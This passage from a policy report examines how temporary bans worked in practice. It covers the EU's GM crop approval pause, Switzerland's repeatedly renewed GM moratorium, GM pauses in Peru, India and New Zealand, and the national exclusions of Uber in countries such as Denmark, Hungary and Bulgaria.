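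The loss to American farmers was probably smaller than the loss of European sales, because they could sell elsewhere. Disdier and Fontagné do not account for these other sales in their own calculation, but they cite earlier research by Smyth and colleagues, who found that Canadian oilseed rape and American maize went to other markets after a short period of losses.

GM feed could still enter the EU during the pause. The EU had already approved the only commercially grown GM soybean for food and feed, so European livestock farmers could keep buying it from abroad, while farmers in most of the EU grew no GM crops. Disdier and Fontagné therefore left soybeans out of their estimates, although soybeans covered 41 million of the world's 68 million hectares of GM crops in 2003. Maize-based feed fared worse. Disdier and Fontagné estimate that American exports of starch residues, which include corn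 gluten feed, were about two-thirds lower than they would have been without the pause.

### Planting decisions in other countries

Argentina lost so little because it had adapted in advance. Its government authorized only GM crops that its main trading partners had already approved, so a delay in EU approval could also delay planting in Argentina. This is the clearest case of the EU's decisions affecting what farmers grew elsewhere, though Argentina's policy would have had some effect even if the EU had merely slowed approvals rather than paused them.

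In 2004 Monsanto largely gave up its herbicide-tolerant wheat. Menrad reports that wheat-importing countries had opposed it, as had American growers who feared losing export markets. The growers were worried about markets outside Europe too, and about whether customers would accept the wheat as well as whether governments would approve it.

The most serious claim concerned food aid. During a 2002 food crisis in southern Africa, some governments at first refused American maize that contained GM grain. The European Commission's *Life Sciences and Biotechnology* (2003) lists their reasons, including health, the environment, patents, and the effect on trade if GM maize spread into their own crops. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the WTO that the moratorium had contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM products and research.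 It may have, since a country that sells food to Europe has reason to keep its crops acceptable there. But trade was only one of several reasons, and European shoppers' dislike of GM food would have worried exporters even without the pause.

GM crops kept spreading despite this. Farmers worldwide planted 59 million hectares of them in 2002 and 68 million in 2003.

### Consumers, supermarkets and vandals

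In the summary of their article, Lheureux and Menrad say the fall in field trials was "mainly due to the de facto moratorium," but in the main text they also cite the public's rejection of GM crops. The evidence fits the explanation with both causes better. The organizations that canceled projects complained about both, and a Commission poll found that just over half of Europeans thought GM food dangerous. Even if approvals had been prompt, a company would have hesitated to test a crop that few people wanted to eat.

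Retailers shrank the market further. Corporate Watch, a British campaign group, reported that most large UK supermarkets had stopped using GM feed for most of their meat and dairy products. Much of that feed was legal to import, so the pause cannot explain the supermarkets' decision. It is hard to say how much retailers mattered across the EU without similar information for other countries.

Activists also destroyed trials. Syngenta gave up testing disease-resistant wheat in Germany after repeated attacks on its fields, according to SeedQuest, and BASF had to keep its potato trials under constant guard. National authorities told the Commission's reviewers that vandals had ended many trials, and the reviewers thought small companies would struggle most with the cost. Such attacks would have discouraged testing even without a pause. Evaluators were still reporting them in 2009 and 2010, and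 they may explain the weak recovery after the pause better than they explain the sudden fall at its start.

Some kinds of GM crop were also disappointing for reasons unrelated to Europe. The share of trials of crops with altered ingredients, such as modified starches and oils, fell in the United States as well as in the EU.

The pause probably caused a substantial part of the fall in trials, because it removed the main reason for running them and trials fell fastest while the pause was in place. Public hostility would very likely have caused some of the fall anyway, and there is no good way to measure either share.

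### Field trials after 2004

Field trials only partly recovered after approvals resumed, which suggests that the pause was not the main obstacle. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that the Joint Research Centre study team had expected a surge. Notifications rose from 56 in 2002 to 111 in 2007, still well below the 1997 peak of 264. Countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 accounted for 31 of the 111, which leaves about 80 for the 15 older members, less than a third of their peak. Spain, the busiest country, requires a new notification every year, so some of the increase may be the same trials counted again.

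The recovery was also narrow. Maize accounted for 81 of the notifications in 2007, while oilseed rape and sugar beet, two of the main test crops of the 1990s, had almost disappeared. Large companies submitted about 35% of notifications in 2003 and almost 80% in 2007, while the share from universities and other research institutes fell to 15%.

The number of notifications later fell again. Ichim's *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* describes a dramatic drop over the previous decade, and by the end of that decade only two EU countries still grew a GM crop.

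Approvals resumed mainly for imports, and the prospects for a company hoping to sell seed to European farmers were almost as poor in 2007 as in 2001. The weak recovery therefore doesn't prove that the pause had little effect. The pause may also have done lasting harm to smaller companies. Lheureux and Menrad had warned that those that stopped GM research would probably not return to it, and by 2007 small and medium-sized companies were filing an even smaller share of notifications than the 6% they had filed in the 1990s.

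## Why are some moratoria renewed for decades?

In 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year pause on growing GM crops. Parliament has since extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030, for a total of 25 years. Peru has extended a similar ten-year pause to 24 years, and India halted one GM vegetable in 2010 without setting an end date. Such pauses tend to continue when lawmakers find it easier to agree on another delay than on permanent rules, and when few people notice what they lose from the delay.

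### Switzerland's five extensions

The Swiss moratorium began with a popular initiative that 55.7% of voters supported. It banned the marketing of GM plants, seeds and animals for use in farming, forestry or gardening, but did not apply to research, field trials or imported GM food and feed. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), in which the government argued for the fourth extension, the initiative's organizers mainly wanted Swiss farmers to be able to market their produce as GM-free. The government also expected the moratorium to give time for research and for rules to protect conventional farming.

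| Decision | New end date | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Popular vote, November 2005 | November 2010 | A GM-free image for Swiss farming, and public opposition to GM food |
| Parliament, March 2010 | November 2013 | Time for a national research program to report |
| Parliament, 2013 | November 2017 | Public opposition, and GM-free farming as a mark of quality |
| Parliament, 2017 | December 2021 | The same |
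| Parliament, March 2022 | December 2025 | Unanswered legal and scientific questions about gene editing |
| Parliament, June 2025 | December 2030 | Time to pass a law on gene-edited plants |

Waiting for a research report stops being a reason for a moratorium once the report arrives, but public opposition and a marketing advantage can last indefinitely. After 2013, it was hard to say what would have to happen for the pause to end.

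### What the research program found

The government asked for the program, NRP 59, in the same year as the vote. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants* describes the program as a response to a controversy that was especially strong in Switzerland. Researchers carried out about 30 projects between 2007 and 2011. They found no harm to beneficial organisms, microorganisms or soil fertility, and no risk to human health, according to AgroPages' *Study shows GM plants pose low risk* (2012). TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists* reported that they also concluded farmers could grow GM and conventional crops side by side at a small extra cost.

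Parliament extended the pause the next year anyway. The program's findings were about safety, but the reasons Parliament gave in 2013 were about what consumers wanted and how Swiss farmers could sell their produce, which no field experiment could have refuted. When the government consulted on the second extension after that, the Swiss universities, the academies of sciences and the National Science Foundation took no explicit position, noting that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

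The researchers also found that the GM crops then available offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit, though better traits could change that, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *No danger* (2012). This weakened the case for ending the pause, because farmers had little reason to lobby for the crops even though the researchers had called them safe.

Opponents also disputed the results. GMWatch's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012) relays a Swiss campaign group's complaint that the final report was biased, and notes that the program had not evaluated long-term risks, which four years of projects can't rule out. Others doubted the finding on coexistence. In an interview with Swissinfo, one skeptic pointed out that Swiss farms share machinery, which would have to be cleaned thoroughly between jobs or replaced.

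### Would expiry leave a legal vacuum?

The National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, backed the latest extension by 153 votes to 42 in March 2025. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025) reports that the aim was to gain time for new approval rules and avoid the gap in the law that supporters argued would otherwise arise.

Since 2010, Switzerland's moratorium on growing GM crops has worked by forbidding officials to issue permits. If it expired, a company would still need a permit, and the Gene Technology Act would still require it to protect the environment, GM-free farming and consumers' freedom of choice. But Switzerland lacks detailed rules on how farmers must keep GM crops apart from neighbors' conventional ones. In its *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2020), the Swiss Federal Council called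 the rules for cultivation rudimentary and incomplete, and said this was because Parliament had repeatedly refused to add provisions on coexistence.

Parliament itself created much of the gap in the rules. During the 2014–2017 extension, the law instructed the government to write rules for the coexistence of GM and non-GM crops before the pause ended. The government proposed a set that included special zones for GM crops, but Parliament clearly rejected it in 2017, extended the pause and deleted the instruction. For the next few years nobody had the job of writing the rules, and by 2020 the government thought it premature to draft any. Nobody urgently needed the rules while the pause lasted, yet their absence had become a reason to continue it.

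Switzerland's moratorium expired at the end of 2021, and Parliament did not adopt the next extension until March 18, 2022, backdating it to January 1, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Prolongation du moratoire actuel sur le génie génétique* (2025). No GM crop reached Swiss fields in those eleven weeks. This is weak evidence of what would happen without a moratorium, because everyone expected the extension and an application takes far longer than eleven weeks. Still, the government thought even a temporary lapse would create enough uncertainty to justify backdating again if the 2025 extension came late.

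### The draft Breeding Technologies Act

Gene editing reopened the debate over the pause. In December 2021 the smaller chamber, the Council of States, voted to exempt gene-edited plants, according to March-Anzeiger's *Ständerat nimmt Genom-Editierung von Gentech-Moratorium aus* (2021). The National Council had already voted for an extension without exemptions. The two chambers eventually extended the pause for all GM plants and ordered the government to draft, by mid-2024, approval rules for plants bred with the new methods that contain no foreign genes.

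The government missed that deadline and then its own revised one of mid-2025. The National Council's Committee for Science, Education and Culture explains in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024) that the government first wanted to study the European Commission's proposal on gene-edited plants, and later decided to write a separate law instead of revising the old one. Its third target was the first quarter of 2026. The committee had asked for a two-year extension of the moratorium, but the government persuaded Parliament to make it five, so that Parliament would not have to extend it again if the bill took longer. That was a sensible precaution, but it also removed the pressure of an early deadline. The business federation economiesuisse complained in *Gentech-Moratorium* that the government had so far not carried out a clear instruction.

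The Swiss federal government published its draft Breeding Technologies Act in April 2025. To qualify, a plant must contain no genes from unrelated species and must offer some added value to farming, the environment or consumers, according to the government's explanatory report. Unlike the new EU regulation, the draft would require every edited plant to undergo an environmental risk assessment, either in Switzerland or abroad. Shoppers would also have to be able to recognize the products, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*.

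The draft has critics on both sides. Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei, an alliance of GM opponents, rejects it in *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025) and wants the new methods to stay under the existing Gene Technology Act. The industry association scienceindustries predicts in *New breeding methods* (2026) that the requirements would make the plants impossible to grow or import in practice. EFBS, the government's expert committee on biosafety, also feared that the proposed Act would bring no practical relief, and thought it unwise to draft a Swiss law before the EU had settled its own.

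The EU has now done so, but in mid-June 2026 the Swiss bill was still a draft and scienceindustries was urging the government to amend it. Even if Parliament passes the Act, the moratorium on transgenic crops will continue.

The EU regulation may force a decision before 2030. Swiss farmers depend heavily on varieties bred abroad, and Switzerland and the EU recognize each other's non-GM varieties. From July 2028, EU breeders will be able to sell many edited plants much like conventional ones, while Swiss law still counts them as GM. Ueli Schmezer, a member of the National Council who campaigns for GM-free food, wants the government to develop detection methods and check all imports, according to Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*. Because laboratories can't detect many of these edits, inspectors would often have to rely on records kept abroad. By contrast, Bruno Studer, a plant-breeding professor,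 warns in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that separate Swiss rules would add red tape and make it harder to exchange plant material with the EU.

### Peru, India and Bangladesh

In December 2011, Peru adopted a ten-year moratorium on growing or raising GM organisms in the country. It allows laboratory research and imports of GM food and feed. Peru is one of the places where people first domesticated the potato, and it has many native varieties of maize and cotton. The government was supposed to use the ten years to catalog these plants and build the laboratories and expertise to judge GM crops. In January 2021, with most of a year left, Peru extended the moratorium to the end of 2035.

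Peru's moratorium law at least gave officials specific work to do, and the environment ministry produced surveys of native crops. But a survey of native maize can also strengthen the case for protecting the crop. Finishing the work was never a condition for lifting the moratorium, and the extension was longer than the original term.

India's moratorium covers Bt brinjal, an eggplant with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to a common insect pest. The national regulator cleared the crop in October 2009. In February 2010, after public hearings in seven cities, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, overruled the regulator and imposed the moratorium. It was to last until independent studies satisfied both the public and professionals that the crop was safe in the long term.

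That condition gives the public something close to a veto, and nobody has the task of measuring whether people are satisfied. The halt also continues without any minister having to renew it. A minister who lifted it would have to take responsibility for a controversial food crop, while one who does nothing rarely has to explain why. In 2019, officials found farmers in the state of Haryana growing Bt brinjal illegally, so the halt has also pushed some cultivation outside the law, though nobody knows how much.

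Bangladesh approved the same technology in October 2013. Its public agricultural research institute had bred the gene into local varieties, and twenty farmers planted the first crop in early 2014. By 2018 more than 27,000 farmers were growing it. A randomized trial by the International Food Policy Research Institute found that farmers who received Bt seed used less pesticide and had higher yields.

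The difference between the two countries probably has little to do with the science, since much of the safety data came from the same Indian company, Mahyco. In Bangladesh, a public institute wanted farmers to grow its own varieties, and the agriculture minister supported it. In India, the applicant was a company partly owned by Monsanto, and several state governments objected. Bangladesh's harvests provide useful evidence about yields and spraying, but not about whether the Indian public is satisfied.

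### Two pauses that ended on schedule

New Zealand's government halted commercial releases of GM organisms in 2001, after a royal commission recommended proceeding with caution. The halt was to end in October 2003. Opponents held large marches and the Green Party fought for an extension, but Parliament passed a new law shortly before the deadline and let the halt expire. The law allows the regulator to approve a GM organism with restrictions on its use, which is called a "conditional release."

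More than twenty years after the moratorium ended, New Zealand farmers still grow no GM crops commercially. The approval process is demanding and many exporters value the country's GM-free reputation, so few companies have had reason to try. This is evidence against the fear that GM crops will spread as soon as a moratorium lapses. In December 2024, a later government introduced a bill to loosen the rules.

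Switzerland let a different moratorium expire. In September 1990, four years after the Chernobyl disaster, 54.5% of voters approved a ten-year halt on permits for new nuclear plants. On the same day they rejected a proposal to phase out nuclear power. The halt probably prevented little, because the industry had abandoned its main project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel, in 1988.

Switzerland's ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants ended on schedule in September 2000. Campaigners proposed another ten years, but 58% of voters rejected the proposal in May 2003. A new Nuclear Energy Act, in force from 2005, allowed new plants but let citizens demand a referendum on each one. Power companies applied to build three in 2008. The government suspended the applications in March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, and in 2017 voters approved a law that bans new plants indefinitely. In August 2025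 the government asked Parliament to lift that ban. The Fukushima accident therefore affected Swiss nuclear policy more than anything that happened during the moratorium.

### What makes renewal likely

The Swiss and Peruvian cases show that a fixed end date can matter little when an extension is easy to pass. In 2013 the Swiss Parliament changed only the date in the law. In 2024 the committee held no consultation because everyone's position was already known. A bill on coexistence requires lawmakers to decide who may plant what and who pays for mistakes, but people who disagree about those rules can still agree to postpone them.

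Legal form also affected whether the pauses were renewed. Both Swiss pauses began as constitutional amendments, and the nuclear one could continue only if campaigners won a second popular vote, which they lost. In 2010, Parliament moved the GM pause into an ordinary law, which it can extend without asking the voters.

Organized groups also benefit from the GM pause. In the government's consultation of 2020 and 2021, most farming organizations, food processors and retailers supported an extension. They can advertise Swiss produce as GM-free, and none of them has to pay to keep GM and non-GM crops apart. The parliamentary committee saw no effect on the Swiss economy. That may be right, but it is hard to count the varieties that breeders never developed for Swiss fields. When the United States and Canada last responded to an extension, they told the World Trade Organization that it was protectionist.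 Switzerland answers that the ruling against the EU does not necessarily apply, because the Swiss pause covers cultivation and still allows food and feed imports.

Electricity companies, the main producers in the nuclear case, opposed the moratorium. They wanted the option to build, and they used it within a decade of the moratorium's end. New Zealand's farmers were divided, but the government wanted the halt to end and had a replacement law ready. Four countries are too few to say which of these differences mattered most. Requiring someone to write the rules by a certain date seems important, but the missed Swiss deadlines suggest that it isn't enough when Parliament is willing to extend the pause.

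### Is renewal a democratic choice?

Defenders of the Swiss pause say that the public does not want GM crops and that Parliament has respected this with each extension, so they don't regard the extensions as a failure to decide. In the 2020–2021 consultation, 80% of the 116 organizations and authorities that gave a view favored extending the pause, and 11% opposed it. All 25 cantons that replied were in favor, although St. Gallen wanted to exempt the new methods. Opponents can demand a referendum on an extension by collecting 50,000 signatures, but no such vote has taken place.

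Albert Rösti, the environment minister, made a related argument for the 2025 extension. "We only lose trust once on these issues," he said, according to Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*. If officials let in a crop that people reject, they may find it harder to get a better one accepted later.

Renewing a moratorium can be reasonable even when scientists have found little risk, because a country may decline a safe product it doesn't want. Regular votes also make the Swiss decision more accountable than India's open-ended halt. This argument is weaker for gene editing. Swiss voters approved the pause seven years before researchers showed that the CRISPR method could cut DNA at a chosen spot, so they never considered it. In 2021 the government said that public attitudes had not changed, citing a 2015 survey and a 2019 election questionnaire.

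If the Swiss want GM-free farming permanently, they could also pass a law without an end date. Opponents of GM crops submitted their Food Protection Initiative in February 2026 to put stricter rules to a popular vote, but it appears to have fallen short of the required number of valid signatures. Its organizers say at least 5,000 signatures went missing during an official recount and have announced a criminal complaint, according to Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026).

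## What happened after countries shut out ride-hailing?

Most countries that shut out Uber in the 2010s later let it back in, usually after it agreed to work with licensed drivers. Some exclusions ended within weeks. Denmark's and Hungary's each lasted almost eight years, and Bulgaria's has continued for eleven.

None of these halts was strictly a temporary moratorium, because the officials responsible set neither an end date nor a condition for lifting them. Uber itself called its departures from Bulgaria and Hungary temporary. The cases still show what had to change before a halted service could return, which in most countries was the company's business model.

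| Country | Uber stopped | Legal form | Uber returned | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | December 2014 | Court injunction | March 2016 | Licensed private-hire drivers |
| Bulgaria | October 2015 | Competition authority's order, backed by a court | Still absent in 2026 | None yet |
| Indonesia | Never, although a ministry announced a ban in December 2015 | Ministry notice | Not applicable | The ministry withdrew the ban the next day |
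| Hungary | July 2016 | New law | June 2024 | Licensed taxis, with the taxi company Főtaxi |
| Taiwan | February 2017 | Much higher fines under the highway law | April 2017 | Licensed rental-car companies, and later taxis |
| Denmark | April 2017 | New taxi law | Early 2025 | Licensed taxis, with the taxi company Drivr |
| Colombia | February 2020 | Competition authority's order | Later the same month | Passengers formally rent a car with a driver |

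### A taxi firm or an information service?

Most of these disputes arose from services that matched passengers with people driving their own cars, often without a taxi license. Uber argued that it only supplied the app. According to *Uber Systems Spain SL (C.J.E.U.)* (2019), a note on the leading European case, the company wanted to be regulated as an "information society service," the EU's term for a paid service supplied online at a customer's request.

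Whether Uber counted as an online service or a transport service affected how far governments could restrict it. EU law generally stops governments from requiring a permit just because a company does business online, and it limits their power to restrict online companies based in other EU countries. Uber ran its European business from the Netherlands. Governments have much more freedom to regulate transport.

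In 2014, a taxi drivers' association called Elite Taxi sued Uber in Barcelona for unfair competition. The Spanish judge referred the question to the EU's highest court in July 2015, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017). On December 20, 2017, the Court ruled that Uber was providing a transport service.

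The judges accepted that connecting a passenger with a driver can in principle be a separate service from the ride. But they found that Uber had also created the supply of rides, since these drivers would not have been carrying passengers without the app. Uber also had a "decisive influence" over the ride itself. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and could remove drivers whose cars or conduct were inadequate.

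EUbusiness reported that the ruling put Uber's service outside the EU's directives on services and electronic commerce. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The service provided by Uber connecting individuals with non-professional drivers* (2017), member states "can therefore regulate the conditions" for such a service. The ruling did not require any country to ban Uber. Bulgaria, Hungary and Denmark had already pushed the company out, so the ruling can't explain their decisions, but it removed Uber's best argument for overturning them.

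Bulgaria's competition authority had used much the same reasoning two and a half years earlier. *Taxi, ride-sourcing and ride-sharing services* (2018), a note Bulgaria submitted to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, describes how the authority compared Uber with two local apps, TaxiMe and Taxistars. All three passed ride requests to drivers and charged them a fee, but the local apps accepted only licensed taxis and let the taxi company set the fare. Uber set the fare itself and did not ask drivers for a taxi license.

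In December 2020 the EU Court reached the opposite conclusion about Star Taxi App, a Romanian service that connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers and neither set nor collected the fares. It classified the app as an information society service. An app company could therefore get more protection from EU law by working with licensed taxis, if it left enough of the business to them.

### Bans that ended within weeks

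Indonesia's transport ministry announced a ban on ride-hailing apps on December 17, 2015. It covered Uber and Go-Jek, a very popular Indonesian motorcycle-taxi service. Passengers protested online, President Joko Widodo publicly objected, and the minister withdrew the ban the next day, saying the apps could fill a gap until public transport was good enough. The ministry wrote rules for app-based taxis in 2016, but only after taxi drivers held large and sometimes violent protests in Jakarta. The ban deserves little credit for those rules because one day left no time to draft them.

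Taiwan raised its maximum fine for unlicensed passenger transport to 25 million Taiwan dollars, about $800,000, in January 2017. Uber suspended its service on February 10 and returned on April 13 with cars and drivers from licensed rental companies. Taxi drivers complained that this was the same service under another name. The lasting change came from a 2019 rule that the transport ministry wrote while Uber was operating. It required rental cars with drivers to charge by the hour or the day, which made short trips impractical, and Uber moved its drivers into a new category of licensed taxi.

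In December 2019, Colombia's competition authority ordered Uber to stop operating, after a taxi company sued it for unfair competition. Uber left on February 1, 2020, and returned on February 20 with an app that changed little for passengers but had them rent a vehicle and its driver for each trip. In June, an appeal court overturned the order because the taxi company had sued too late, so the court did not have to decide whether the original service was legal.

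Uber changed its service more substantially to return to Spain. A judge had stopped UberPOP, which used unlicensed drivers, and Fortune (2016) reported that Uber came back to Madrid with professionally licensed private-hire drivers. The private-hire trade accounted for only about 10% of the city's taxis, so Uber returned on a much smaller scale than it had hoped.

### Eight years in Denmark and Hungary

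Denmark's halt resulted from a new law, so it could not have been a pause to give lawmakers time to write one. Fortune's *New Regulations Prompt Uber to Exit Denmark* (2017) reported Uber's announcement that March that it would leave the next month. Uber had about 2,000 drivers and 300,000 users there. According to The Local, the law required every cab to have a fare meter and sensors that detect whether a seat is occupied. Private cars have no meters, and drivers who worked a few hours a week were unlikely to install them.

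Denmark also penalized drivers for work they did before the halt. Police used payment records from the Dutch tax authorities to prosecute former Uber drivers for running unlicensed taxis. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld fines for four of them, the largest almost half a million kroner (about $75,000).

The new law, which took effect in January 2018, kept Uber out, but it also gave taxi companies more freedom over prices and phased out the old limits on the number of taxis. Uber said that year that it was willing to return under a different model, but it didn't agree on one until 2024, when it made a deal with Drivr, a local taxi company. Drivr supplies the cars and drivers "in keeping with the existing taxi laws," according to The Local. The Local also reported that, before the deal, a Social Democrat spokesperson had contradicted the transport minister, who was from another governing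 party, over whether Uber should come back.

The legal basis for Uber's return therefore already existed when the new law took effect. New permits were scarce until 2021, which would have made it hard to build a fleet from scratch, but partnering with an existing taxi company did not require many. Uber's change of strategy probably mattered more than any further change in the law. In its statement on the Drivr deal, Uber said that in 2017 it had been "focused on confrontation and not cooperation."

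Hungary's case is similar. Uber had operated in Budapest for two years when Parliament passed a law against unlicensed dispatch services, which allowed the authorities to block their apps. Fortune (2016) reported that Uber, which worked with nearly 1,200 drivers, would stop on July 24, 2016, when the law took effect. The company hoped the suspension would be temporary and that talks about new rules would follow.

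Uber announced in February 2024 that it would return to Budapest in partnership with Főtaxi, Hungary's leading taxi company, according to Portfolio's *Uber to return to Budapest after eight years* (2024). The national transport authority gave the last approval on April 16 (Hungary Today (2024)), and service began on June 13. Licensed yellow taxis now carry Uber's passengers. Officials had not relaxed the licensing requirement that drove Uber out. Bolt, Uber's Estonian rival, had worked with licensed taxis in Budapest while Uber was away.

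In both countries, Uber's return looks most like a concession by the company, since it changed its product to fit the law. Denmark also got lasting rules, but those rules caused the halt. Other countries wrote rules without excluding Uber for years. Estonia legalized ride-hailing with private cars in 2017 and Romania regulated it in 2019, both while the apps were in use.

### Bulgaria and the app that stayed

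Uber started in Sofia, the Bulgarian capital, on December 9, 2014. It charged 0.40 leva (about €0.20) per kilometer, nearly half the usual taxi fare, according to Publics.bg's *Uber Launches Car Sharing App Platform in Sofia* (2014). The competition authority ordered it to stop on June 30, 2015, and the Supreme Administrative Court backed the order. Uber kept operating for several days before halting the service on October 6, according to Novinite. Its Bulgarian manager called the halt temporary and said the company had not given up on the market. Parliament was about to debate an "anti-Uber" amendment that would allow only registered drivers to carry paying passengers.

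In April 2026 Bulgaria was still the only EU country without a global ride-hailing platform, according to a press release from eCabs, a company that sells software to taxi firms (The Business Picture, *Bulgaria's leading taxi operator migrates to eCabs Technologies' platform*, 2026). eCabs expected the platforms to arrive that year, but it had a commercial reason to tell taxi firms that competition was coming.

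After Uber stopped operating in Bulgaria, a smaller app called Maxim continued to offer rides in drivers' own cars. A Russian national managed it there for an offshore owner. According to BTA's *Competition Watchdog Orders Shared Ride Platform Maxim to End Operation* (2019), licensed taxi operators said Maxim had 1,000 to 1,500 cars in Sofia, compared with about 6,000 taxis. Those operators had an interest in making the problem look large. Maxim had been in Bulgaria since 2014, so Uber's exit did not create it. Some of Uber's drivers and passengers very likely switched to Maxim, but nobody seems to have counted them.

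The competition authority ordered Maxim to stop in May 2019 and fined it 3,520 leva, or 8% of its annual revenue. The revenue it counted must have been only 44,000 leva (about €22,500), or 44 leva for each of the 1,000 cars that taxi operators estimated Maxim had. Either the operators had greatly overestimated the fleet or most of Maxim's income never appeared in the accounts that the authority used. Either way, the fine was too small to be a deterrent. Uber, which had a corporate reputation and a large business elsewhere in the EU, had faced a fine of 50,000 leva according to BTA's *Competition Regulator Fines Uber*, or 100,000 leva for each of two companies according to Novinite.

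Maxim was still available in 2022, when the transport minister wrote to Google and Apple about removing it from their app stores (BTA's *Transport Minister*). In November 2026, more than seven years after the first order, officials had a court decision that let them demand the removal of Maxim and two related apps, TUDA and TAXSEE. Сега's *Такси приложенията "Максим" ще бъдат свалени от Google Play и App Store* (2026) reports that the organized-crime police sent the demand to both stores. Removal stops new downloads and updates but does not by itself delete the app from phones that already have it.

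The Bulgarian order stopped the company that was easiest to punish, but a more obscure one kept operating. Elsewhere, people mostly moved to legal alternatives. In Budapest they took ordinary taxis or Bolt, according to the travel guide Just Budapest, and in Colombia rival apps such as DiDi and Cabify kept running because the order applied only to Uber. The replacements were local in all these places because a ride needs a nearby car and driver, whereas a blocked chatbot can still run on a server abroad.

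### Prices, waiting times and earnings

There is surprisingly little evidence of how the national exclusions affected passengers and drivers. Denmark planned the most thorough review. Its politicians agreed to evaluate the new taxi law after one, three and six years, according to Folketinget (2019), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question. But when a member of parliament asked whether it had become easier to get a taxi, the transport minister, Ole Birk Olesen, had no figures. He could say only that more permits were in circulation, which should improve coverage, other things being equal.

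The Danish Ministry of Transport, which carried out the first evaluation, mostly used data from 2018 and 2019 and warned that they supported only limited conclusions. Another evaluation was under way in May 2024 (Danielsen 2024). Even with better data, a before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of losing Uber, because the law that drove the company out also loosened price controls and allowed more taxis. Fares might fall even if Uber's former customers were worse off. The pandemic then disrupted taxi travel everywhere.

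Fares at the time suggest that shutting out ride-hailing cost some passengers money. Uber's rides in Sofia cost just over half as much as a taxi, and its first service in Budapest was also far cheaper, according to Daily News Hungary's *Ominous signs*. But these fares are a poor guide to what passengers would have paid over the next eight years, since Uber often set low fares to enter a market and raised them later. Part of the price difference also came from costs that unlicensed drivers avoided, but probably not all of it, since Uber still promised fares 30% below a standard cab in Madrid after it switched to licensed drivers.

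The best evidence on a sudden exit comes from one city, Austin, Texas. Uber and Lyft left in May 2016 after voters upheld fingerprint checks for drivers, and returned a year later when the state overrode the city's rules. Robert Hampshire of the University of Michigan and his colleagues surveyed about 1,800 people who had used the two apps. For the kind of trip they used to make with them, about four in ten had switched to another ride-hailing app, about as many drove themselves, and only around 3% took public transport. Some riders found drivers through a Facebook group with tens of thousands of members, where nobody enforced the background checks that had caused the dispute.

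The survey depended on people's memories and on who chose to answer. Austin is also unusual because several smaller apps that accepted the checks expanded within weeks. Most of Uber's former customers in Denmark had no comparable service to switch to, so presumably more of them than in Austin took taxis, drove or stayed at home.

The nearest evidence on drivers' earnings comes from Uber's arrival in American cities. Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey used difference-in-differences to compare cities that Uber had entered with cities it had not yet reached, and found that the hourly earnings of salaried taxi drivers fell by about 10%, while the number of such jobs did not fall. A ban might protect taxi drivers from a loss of that size, but it would also end the income that people earned by driving for Uber. American studies conflict on whether road deaths rose or fell after ride-hailing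 arrived, so they offer no firm basis for predicting how a ban would affect them.

### Public protection or protection for taxi companies?

Regulators had a reasonable complaint about unequal rules. In Bulgaria a taxi driver must pass an exam, be psychologically fit and have no conviction for certain crimes. Each car needs a license from the municipality and a meter with a "fiscal memory," which records fares for tax purposes. A driver who skips all this can charge less without being more efficient. The Bulgarian authority treated Uber's cheaper service as unfair competition because Uber had saved its drivers the cost of the licenses.

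Workers' rights are a weaker argument for these particular bans. The Danish, Hungarian and Bulgarian measures concerned permission to carry passengers and did not settle whether drivers were employees. The EU addressed that question separately in a 2024 directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026.

Critics reply that much taxi regulation protects existing companies from competition. Uber made this argument when it left Sofia, citing calls from competition authorities in several countries for rules that favor customers over established firms, according to Publics.bg's *Uber Temporarily Halts Service in Bulgaria* (2015). Uber stood to gain, but Bulgaria's competition authority largely agreed. In March 2015, three months before it ordered Uber to stop, the authority advised abolishing limits on the number of taxis because they kept newcomers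 out "without bringing any positive results." It also objected to minimum fares, which it thought protected inefficient firms without guaranteeing quality.

The authority's two positions are consistent, since it can enforce a licensing law while asking politicians to change it. Safety and tax are good reasons to check drivers and record fares, but not to cap the number of qualified drivers. A government that mainly cared about safety and tax could have admitted every driver who met the standards. Denmark moved in that direction when it phased out its limits. In 2014 Bulgaria let municipalities set minimum fares, despite two earlier opinions from the authority against them, and both the minimum fares and the caps were still in place in 2018.

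Working with taxi companies has brought a different competition problem. In May 2025 Uber bought Denmark's largest taxi company, Dantaxi, and said the deal would connect riders with more than 3,500 drivers in 75 of the country's 98 municipalities (Dantaxi, 2025). Drivr's customers could already book through Uber's app, so two former competitors now shared a platform (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, *Competition authority requires Uber and Dantaxi merger to be notified*, 2025). In August 2026 the competition council approved the purchase on condition that Uber sell a large part of Dantaxi, because its investigators had found a risk of higher prices, worse service and worse terms for taxi owners (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, *Uber is required to divest a significant part of Dantaxi*, 2026).

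## Did grounding drones give regulators time to write rules?

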